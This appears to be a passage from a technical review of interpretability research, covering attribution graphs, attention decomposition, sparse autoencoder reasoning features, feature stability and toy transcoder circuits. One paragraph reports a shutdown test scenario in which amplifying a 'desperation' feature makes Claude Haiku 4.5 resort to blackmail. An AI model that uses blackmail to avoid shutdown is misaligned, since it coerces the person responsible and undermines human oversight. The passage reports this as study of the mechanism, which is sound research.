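The researchers also looked for ordinary text that would mislead the counting heads. They found that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one can attend to "@@" instead. In records of code changes, this string marks a place where a new count might reasonably start.

They inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length. The heads attended to it, and it disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break. To check whether any odd insertion would do the same, they tried 180 two-character strings. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break but left it as the top prediction. The few with a large effect were mostly related to code or used as separators, such as "}}" and "||". Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to affect the prediction more.

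This test is valuable because the researchers chose the misleading input based on their account of the heads, and they only had to edit the text. It is less specific than setting the count directly, because code symbols might also make Haiku less confident that it is reading wrapped prose, which would lower the probability of a line break without changing the count.

### What the graph leaves out

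An attribution graph represents the comparison of character count and line width as several count features, several width features and the edges between them. These can all be correct, but a document with lines of 100 characters would involve different features, and a reader comparing the two graphs could easily miss that the operation is the same. Neither graph shows the simpler description, one curve shifted along another. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of understanding the many pieces a "complexity tax". Haiku's features for sums, which also cover overlapping ranges, may take similar extra effort to understand.

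The researchers would probably not have found the curves without the features. They first tried probes and patching alone, and failed because they didn't know to separate the count from the line width and didn't expect the width to be represented only on newlines. The features led them to the right quantities, though dozens of them looked like vague "newline" features until the researchers plotted their activity on rewrapped text. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication, also found that automatic feature descriptions can mislead.

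Finding the curve also required knowing which quantity to vary, which is easy for a character count and much harder for something like the harmfulness of a request. Not every ordered quantity forms a neat curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found one-dimensional curves where the model could get the quantity from the token itself. When it had to combine information from several positions, the representations had more dimensions or no clear structure. Haiku's character count combines many positions and still forms a clean curve, so this division may not hold for all models or tasks.

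### Attention that standard graphs hold fixed

Both the counting and the comparison depend on where heads attend, and a standard attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed. Such a graph can show that information from a newline reached the current token, but not that this happened because the line was nearly full.

The same gap affects a much simpler prompt. Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, French for "The opposite of 'small' is", with "grand", meaning "big". In the standard graph, features for smallness excite features for largeness. In another prompt, the same smallness features might help the model write "tiny", so the important question is why they lead to largeness here. Anthropic's researchers suspected that "opposite" features make certain heads attend to "petit", and that these heads reverse the meaning of what they copy. A graph with fixed attention patterns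 can't show the first of these steps, so the "opposite" features could be essential to the answer without any edge representing their effect on attention.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill the gap by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. An SAE writes the residual stream at each token as a sum of active features, a constant and an error. Substituting these sums for both **x** vectors in the score and multiplying out gives

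$$\mathrm{score} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(\mathbf{x}_q)\,f_j(\mathbf{x}_k)\,\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{d}_j\right) + \text{terms with constants and errors}$$

If a query feature has an activity of 2, a key feature has an activity of 3, and the matrix gives the pair a weight of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Sorting the pairs by how much they add shows which combinations make the head attend to a token.

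The researchers also need to know which heads carry a given edge. Between transcoder features several layers apart, information can travel through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers, so each route passes through at most one head. For a source feature *s* and target feature *t*, with directions **d** and activations *a*, the contribution of head *h* is

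$$\alpha_h\,(\mathbf{d}_t \cdot W_{OV}^{h}\,\mathbf{d}_s)\,a_s\,a_t$$

Here α is the head's attention to the source token, and the matrix with the subscript *OV* determines what the head copies. The drawback is that edges through MLPs lose the linearity they have with transcoders and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

For the antonym prompt, this method found a limited set of heads that carry the edges from "small" to "large". When the researchers suppressed "opposite" features in these heads' queries, which help determine what the heads attend to, "grand" became much less likely and Haiku started to predict "petit" or synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing adjective features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. These results support the suspected mechanism.

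### A missing intermediate step

The method can also show that a step one would expect is missing. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the one in the question. Instead, one group of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, another group does so when they don't, and each group outputs a different verdict.

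To test this, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads. The answer switched from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, where features for numbers five apart interact with the "5". Again, they saw no clear sign that Haiku first works out 23. A standard graph would not have settled this, because in both banana prompts the edges come from similar features on "banana", and the main difference is which heads carry them.

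### Limits of feature pairs

Because of softmax, how much a head attends to a token depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. A head may therefore attend to one token mainly because the others scored lower, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. The basic formula for the score also leaves out the position information that many models add when they compute queries and keys.

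A list of feature pairs can explain one example without giving a general rule. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head from the line-breaking study that helps compute line width, and found that it also links the parts of long words and of years. Haiku's tokenizer splits 1776, for example, into "1" and "776". The head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, but the feature pairs for individual years made sense and suggested that it handles all years from 1000 to 1999. The attention patterns had not revealed the limit either.

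The method gave a clearer result in verse. Luger and colleagues found a head in Haiku that attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and promotes another line break. The main pair of features behind this attention is one for the vowel sound at the end of a line and one for a newline after an "ee" sound. So Haiku can use a rhyme sound stored on a newline to predict where a line will end, as well as to choose its last word.

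Splitting attention scores into feature pairs adds complexity, just as splitting a count into features does. For a boundary head, the top pair joined "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" with "the current character count is 35–50", and other widths need other pairs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a few dimensions in which queries and keys align when attention is high, without using a dictionary. This could describe a shift between two curves more directly, if researchers know which quantity to contrast.

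### Making attention sparse

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every possible link between two tokens in a head. The gate is open or closed at random, with a probability that depends on the query and key:

$$P(\text{gate}_{ij}\ \text{open}) = \sigma(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j)$$

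Further training then reduces the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss close to its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links with a loss target of 3.50, compared with an original loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44% with a target of 2.29, compared with an original loss of 2.25.

To see whether this simplifies attribution graphs, the researchers trained CLTs on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and made ten graphs. For each edge, they counted how many key-query pairs it took to account for 90% of the attribution. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs on average, and 3.4 times fewer heads. Calculating the attention contributions for a graph took minutes instead of hours, because a closed gate contributes exactly zero.

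One of their prompts, "The opposite of 'large' is", is close to the French one, and GPT-2 completes it with "small". In the sparse model, five key-query pairs account for 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the answer. In the original model, it takes more than forty heads to account for the same share. Draye and colleagues see their result as agreeing with the Haiku study, but the details differ. In Haiku, "opposite" features act on the queries at the last token. In sparse GPT-2, they act on the keys along with the "large" features, while the queries depend mostly on features for the punctuation around the word. The two models may solve the problem differently.

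The extra training may also have changed how GPT-2 solves the task. A similar loss shows that the sparse version predicts text about as well as the original, but not that it takes the same steps, so its graphs are primarily evidence about the sparse model. When researchers can't retrain a model, they still have to explain the attention it already has. They can do this with the graphs with attention nodes in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, which the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed.

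## Features labelled as reasoning

Most features in the cases so far stand for things that are easy to check, such as a state, a rhyme sound or a number of characters. Researchers have also reported features for reflection, uncertainty and the exploration of alternatives. These labels are much harder to check, because a "reflection" feature should be active when a model re-examines its own work, not just when the text contains words that people tend to use while doing so.

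### Ten words and 46 features

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to write out long reasoning before answering. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the output of layer 19, using equal amounts of chat and reasoning text.

They began with words. They compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that were much more common in the reasoning, of the same kind as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". They then scored every feature by how much of its activity falls near those words:

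$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = s_i^{\text{near}}\,H_i^{0.7} - s_i^{\text{elsewhere}}$$

Here *s* is the feature's average activity as a share of the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the ten words to three tokens after it. The factor *H* is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one. A feature with a share of 0.002 near the words and 0.0005 elsewhere scores 0.0015 if *H* is 1 and −0.0005 if *H* is 0. The researchers took the 200 highest-scoring features, read the texts that activate them, and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

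To see what the features do, they added each one to the residual stream at twice its maximum normal activity while the model solved problems. They tried all 46 on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or lowered it slightly, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points. They then ran the best nine on two more benchmarks, along with a feature that had shortened the model's reasoning. These are some of the results, with the average length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens in brackets:

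| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| Uncertainty (61104) | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| Exploration (25953) | 60.0% (12.8) | 94.2% (4.2) | 53.0% (8.1) |
| Reflection (4395) | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| Reflection (46691) | 56.7% (14.0) | 94.2% (4.2) | 54.0% (8.0) |
| Shorter reasoning (3942) | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

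The changes in length are clearer than the gains in accuracy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain there is four more correct answers and the smallest is one. The gains on MATH-500 are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the features for doing well on it. Longer reasoning can't explain every gain, since the uncertainty feature improved accuracy most on AIME while shortening the reasoning on all three benchmarks.

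Even a reliable gain from steering wouldn't show what the features represent. If a feature only promotes the word "wait", steering it makes the model write "wait" more often. A model that has learned to recheck its work after that word will then do so, but the rechecking comes from the rest of the model.

Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the features are specific to reasoning models. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with ordinary text, then trained it further with reasoning text, with activations from the reasoning model, or with both. They counted a feature as present if the new SAE had one with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. None of the 46 features were present at the start or after changing only the model, and 4% appeared after changing only the text. With both changes, 51% to 60% appeared, depending on which change came first. Reasoning text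 alone therefore doesn't produce most of these features. But a model that has learned to use "wait" as a cue might well represent the word differently from one that hasn't, so the result fits both interpretations.

### Inserting the words into ordinary text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to separate reasoning from its wording. They ran their main experiments on two Gemma 3 models and the same DeepSeek model, for which they used Galichin's SAE. In each model, they picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text.

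For each feature, they found the tokens that activate it most in reasoning text and inserted a few of them, three in most versions of the test, into 64-token passages of web text. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, which is the feature's average activity with the insertion minus its average without it, divided by the standard deviation. If the average rises from 10 to 14 and the standard deviation is 5, *d* is 0.8, which by convention is a large effect. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by its strongest response. The table gives the percentage of features in each class for some of the models. The text sets are s1K, which consists of hard maths problems, and General Inquiry, which covers many subjects.

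| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B, 19 | s1K | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B, 19 | General Inquiry | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 22 | s1K | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 22 | s1K | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 | s1K | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 13 | General Inquiry | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

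In the main experiments, 45% to 90% of the features responded to the inserted words, including those with small effects, and 23% to 66% showed large effects. A minority of strong responses can also produce a large average. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, inserting words raised the mean activity from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on reasoning text, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half its value on reasoning text.

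A feature can respond to a few words and still be labelled correctly. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would respond if someone inserted the bridge's name into a recipe. Inserting words this way matters as a test of features labelled as reasoning because "reasoning" is supposed to mean more than a set of words.

### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues ran a harder test on features that had not responded to the insertions, using up to 20 features for each combination of model, layer and text. The language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern each feature detects, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that fit the pattern, which counted if it activated the feature to at least half its maximum. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that had strongly activated the feature, which counted if the activity stayed below 5% of the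 maximum. None of the 248 features in the main experiments passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B was highly active on a solution containing the words "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers", for a problem in which Jane gives away four of her seven stickers. It was also active on a passage in which someone "comprehensively" filters a water supply and "thoroughly" inspects the tanks, but not on a plain solution to the sticker problem. Gemini's explanation, which seems right, is that the feature detects first-person accounts full of such adverbs and of words like "first" and "next".

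Other cases are less clear. A second feature was active on text about splitting a multiplication into easier parts. The counterexample begins "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately". The researchers count this as text without reasoning, but it is a plan broken into steps, and a feature for planning in steps ought to respond to it. The paraphrases have a similar problem because many turn someone's deliberation into a finished explanation. A feature for being about to check a result should be inactive when the text no longer contains any checking.

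The experiments therefore count strongly against any of these features representing reasoning in general, however the reasoning is worded. They are weaker evidence against a narrower label such as "deliberating in the first person". The study also has no positive control. The researchers didn't put features with undisputed labels through the same search, so it is hard to know how many of those would survive it. The study also doesn't test the 46 features directly, because Ma and colleagues chose their candidates by contrast between texts and not by ReasonScore.

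The study also found that, in the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for the maths problems were also in the top 100 for General Inquiry. This result is harder to explain away, because a general reasoning feature should stand out whatever the subject.

The researchers also steered three of their own features in Gemma 3 12B. They describe the results as minimal changes or losses, but accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the steering probably damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer. The drops are therefore little evidence of what the features represent.

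### Why a dictionary might prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues suggest why an SAE would find cue words and miss the reasoning. They assume that a cue such as "wait" always uses the same direction in the residual stream, while the rest of the reasoning varies from text to text and spreads over many directions. As in the SAE loss described earlier, the sparsity penalty subtracts λ/2 from each component and sets any component smaller than that to zero.

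Suppose λ is 2, so the penalty removes 1. A cue of size 3 survives as a feature with an activity of 2. Now suppose that the reasoning also has a total size of 3 but is spread evenly over 100 directions. Each direction then contains only 0.3, and all of them go to zero. In the general version, the reasoning component has typical size *b* and random amounts in *n* directions, and the expected squared size of what survives is at most

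$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

With the numbers above, *u* is about 3.3 and less than 0.1% of the squared size survives, even if the dictionary contains every direction that the reasoning uses. The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is close to what is in dispute. If reflection did have one, that direction would survive the same penalty.

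Sorting the text by what each reasoning step does might avoid the dependence on words. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) trained SAEs on activations for whole reasoning steps in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and used GPT-5 to classify each step as reflection, backtracking or something else. Reflection and backtracking were clearly separate from other steps but overlapped with each other, so even at this level "reflection" may be too precise a label. The text GPT-5 classifies also includes the cue words, so this method doesn't fully remove the dependence on them either.

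### Splitting and absorption

Even when a feature affects the output in the way its label suggests, the label can mislead about which cases the feature covers, partly because researchers choose how many features a dictionary has. In *feature splitting*, a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Templeton and colleagues documented this in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Haiku's many narrow "say during" features may be another case. An analyst who suppresses one of the narrow features and sees no effect could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

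*Feature absorption* leaves gaps that are harder to notice. In an example from Chanin and colleagues that Ma and colleagues summarise, a dictionary has one feature for words starting with "s" and another for the word "short". The narrower feature can fire on "short" in place of the broader one, even though the word starts with "s".

This lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the vector for "short" is the sum of two directions at right angles, each of length 1, one for the initial letter and one for the word. Using two features adds a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along the sum, which has length √2, reconstructs the vector equally well with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "starts with s" feature can then stay off for "short" even though its strongest examples still look right, and this would not mean that the model lacks the information. The same could be true of a reasoning feature that is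 inactive on a paraphrase, if a narrower feature has replaced it there.

### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Training an SAE twice on the same data can also give different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that an SAE's features are "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a full list of what the model uses.

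In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features recurred. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on the same data in the same order. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. Much longer training reduced this unstable group only to about 8%. Far more features recurred than in Paulo and Belrose's work, possibly because the dictionaries were smaller and the model was simpler.

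The unstable features tended to be rarer and more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones. They also mattered less individually. Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Yet the unstable features together occupied much the same region of the residual stream in every run, although each run divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data, in which 80 known features pointed in all directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. For features like these, it is safer to say that the model represents something in the region than to make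 a claim about any one feature.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. The figures above are for SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features per token. In one comparison, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable with the older ReLU design, although the reconstruction was worse. Galichin's SAE is of this older type, so instability may be a smaller problem for the 46 reasoning features. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a training change that makes dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B agree more closely across seeds.

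### Plausible features in random networks

A stricter check is to look for features in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models.

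A random network still gives each token its own vector, so a feature can respond reliably to one word, and a description that names the word will be correct. Such a feature isn't evidence that the model has learned anything about the word. A description can therefore score highly even if the feature plays no part in any useful computation.

Stability across seeds distinguishes a trained model from one with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although the automatic descriptions could still score highly.

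In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained models and made the dictionary partly random instead. Several of them had earlier reported the reasoning features. Their most successful version kept every feature direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, descriptions of these features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE.

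Another test measured causal editing, such as making a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for the city. The restricted dictionaries scored about the same as normal ones, 0.73 against 0.72, so success at this sort of edit isn't enough to show that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

The directions in this version are only partly random, however. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to the starting point, so training can still change it substantially. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and they did not run the experiment on transcoders, which attribution graphs use.

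### Naming the groups in a graph

Grouping labelled features into supernodes by hand requires another judgement and can take one to two hours per graph. Two teams have tried to automate the grouping, both on Gemma 2 2B.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) names a feature by how it behaves on several related prompts. In the Dallas prompt, one feature is most active on "is", which is not enough to identify its role. A language model then writes four or five similar sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The feature peaks on "is", "the" or "as" in these sentences, usually just before the word "capital", so fixed rules classify it as "say capital". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

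For the Dallas graph, this put 458 features into eight supernodes, with a replacement score of 0.53. A published human annotation of the same graph has 21 features in five supernodes and a score of 0.30. To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed one state's supernodes and amplified another's, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. They let attention respond freely, which makes this a harder test than constrained patching. The controls were random features from the same layers and features with high influence in the graph:

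| Type of question | Swaps tested | Supernodes | Random features | High-influence features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

In swaps that made Austin the target, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the human ones for 38. The labels pick out features that affect the answer. The success rates count the best result for each pair over seven combinations of supernodes and a range of strengths, but the random control was scored the same way. A bigger limitation is that some combinations include the supernodes for the answer itself. Amplifying "say Austin" can produce "Austin" without involving Texas, so a success doesn't always confirm the intermediate step.

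Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. They ask GPT-5 mini to group features based on their descriptions, which costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. They tested this on 15 graphs that people had annotated, by asking another language model to recognise each group's members from the group's description. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of similar size and 67% of the time for human ones. This comparison may favour the automatic groups, because language models both wrote their descriptions and judged them.

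The capitals test is more convincing. For 97 of 100 questions with a state or country as the hidden step, the method found a supernode for that step. Suppressing the supernode made the right answer less likely, and doubling it had the opposite effect. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure, which fits the earlier finding that operand plots reveal far more than top examples.

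Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia. A language model picked ten for people to read, and two of these seemed interesting. In one, the prompt ends "the highway begins to follow the North" and Gemma continues "Fork of the Flathead River". Features for rivers are already active before "Fork", which the researchers interpret as planning. Without an intervention, this example is only a good candidate for planning, but a search like this could begin to show how common planning is.

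### Features that look alike and act differently

Automatic labels are usually based on the texts that activate a feature and the output words it promotes, but this evidence can fail to distinguish features that affect the model's answer differently. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, preliminary notes from Anthropic, describe two features that are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Both fire on the word "green" in similar texts and raise the logits of words for green, but suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

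The two features differ in what they connect to. Goel and colleagues ranked each feature's later connections by virtual weight, adjusted for how often the two connected features are active together. The feature that changed the answer connects to features for naming colours, while the other connects to features for writing colours as codes, as web designers do. The researchers therefore asked for the code for green, and suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

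To see whether connections help in general, they collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. On the scale below, 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right one |
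|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the standard evidence, the ranking was barely better than guessing. The test used only ten deliberately difficult groups, so this doesn't mean that ordinary labels are nearly worthless. The words a feature promotes look like direct evidence of its role, but they added almost nothing here. Connections helped more, though much of the uncertainty remained.

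The same team tried the method on features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Haiku normally refuses. Several features activated most strongly on similar texts, but only one connected to features that suggested acting on desperation, while the rest connected to features for discussing it. Amplifying that one made Haiku resort to blackmail, but amplifying the others did not. This shows that the feature can cause blackmail when researchers amplify it, but not that it would be responsible if a model resorted to blackmail without steering.

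## Small networks where the true circuit is known

Researchers who study a large model have to judge an attribution graph without knowing the model's real steps. In a small network, they can set the weights by hand, so they know the steps and can check whether a transcoder trained to imitate the network recovers them. In one such experiment, the transcoder added a feature that the network doesn't have, and in another, it left out one of the network's steps.

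### A feature the network doesn't have

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, started with a network that takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. It needs two ReLU neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

When the training inputs were random, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one particular input, **p** = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which contributes

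$$\mathbf{p}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(k\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

This transcoder feature fires on **p** and outputs **p**, which is correct because the absolute value of 1 is 1. But the network has no neuron for **p** and handles the three numbers separately, so only the transcoder had memorised this input.

The difference appears when the input changes slightly. With *k* = 2 and *b* = 5, for example, the feature's activity on **p** is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, so the output is right. If the first number rises to 1.1, the network's first three outputs become 1.1, 1 and 1. But the feature's activity becomes 2 × 3.1 − 5 = 1.2, so on its own it would output 1.2 for all three.

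The sparsity penalty makes training favour the extra feature. With both constants set to 1, the tanh penalty described earlier is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 for a feature that writes a vector of length 1, so the total penalty for handling **p** with three separate features is about 2.28. The penalty for one feature that writes all of **p**, which has length √3, is tanh(√3) ≈ 0.94. Olah found that how much the transcoder memorised depended on the product of how often the input recurred and how strongly training pushed for sparsity.

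Real training text also contains many repeated passages, such as software licences. Language models memorise some of them, and a feature for a memorised passage would be correct. Looking at the feature alone doesn't show whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

Olah's proposed repair uses the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at **p**, the network's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, since each output depends only on its own input. With the illustrative feature, every entry is 2. Olah added a penalty for the squared difference between the two tables:

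$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

In the example, three entries differ by 1 and six differ by 2, so the penalty is 3 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 27. Comparing full Jacobians would take a lot of computation in a large model, but training can estimate the difference with much less by moving the input in a random direction and comparing how the two outputs change. In the toy network, the penalty removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three separate numbers remained slightly distorted.

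The repair might not work as well in a language model. A transcoder could satisfy the new penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, which change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is the right goal. If a model spreads a feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, its Jacobian will contain traces of those other features, which a transcoder need not copy.

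### A two-step circuit rewritten in one step

Olah points out that a per-layer transcoder can depart only so far from the model because it has to match the model's activations after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom because a feature in the first layer can write part of a later layer's output directly. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested how this freedom affects what a CLT learns.

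They built a two-layer network that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is 1 or −1. The answer is true when *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1. If *c* and *d* differ, either *g* or *h* is 1. The second layer has a single neuron, which fires only when both pairs differ:

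$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure for sparsity it never activated a single second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features did all the work. Four of them each recognise one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, then write the correct outputs for both layers. A simplified version of one such feature is

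$$T = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

The table compares it with the network on four of the inputs. The neurons *f* and *h* are 0 in every row.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *g* | *i* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*T* equals *i* in every row, but it is calculated from the inputs alone. Three similar features, with the signs reversed for one pair of inputs or both, cover the other true cases. The sum of the four features equals *i* on all 16 inputs. A graph built from such features would have edges from the inputs to *T* and from *T* to the answer. It would not show that *i* depends on *e* and *g*, although the network calculates *i* only from the first-layer neurons.

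Lange and colleagues confirmed that the network needs both steps by cutting the connection between its layers, after which the network stopped working. It failed because *i* depends on *e*. In the last row of the table, *e* is set to 0 and the inputs stay the same, so *i* falls to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, while *T* stays at 1.

Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly and kept both steps. Their second-layer features read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*. First-layer features could not write the second layer's output, so the second layer needed its own features.

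### Why the penalty favours the shortcut

In the last row, a decomposition that follows the network has three active features, one each for *e*, *g* and *i*. *T* can write all three values by itself. If each value has length 1, the penalties are the same as in Olah's example, about 2.28 for three features and 0.94 for one. Both solutions reconstruct the outputs perfectly, so the lower penalty favors *T*.

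Extra decoders add little to the CLT penalty because it uses the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of *N* layers has a joined length of √*N*, whereas *N* separate features that each write one of these vectors have a total length of *N*. For nine layers, the lengths are 3 and 9. The penalty's tanh flattens at large values, so the extra decoders add even less. CLTs that only limit the number of active features don't penalize extra decoders at all.

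This kind of shortcut needs one feature for every input combination that makes the answer true. That means four features here, but 1,024 for an AND of ten XORs, which the two-step network could compute with only 21 neurons. The size of the dictionary therefore puts some limit on how much a CLT can collapse. Since the penalty applies only to active features, a larger dictionary can hold more shortcuts. This may be one reason why Anthropic's larger CLTs matched the original model's responses to disturbances less closely than smaller ones did.

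### Copenhagen and Denmark

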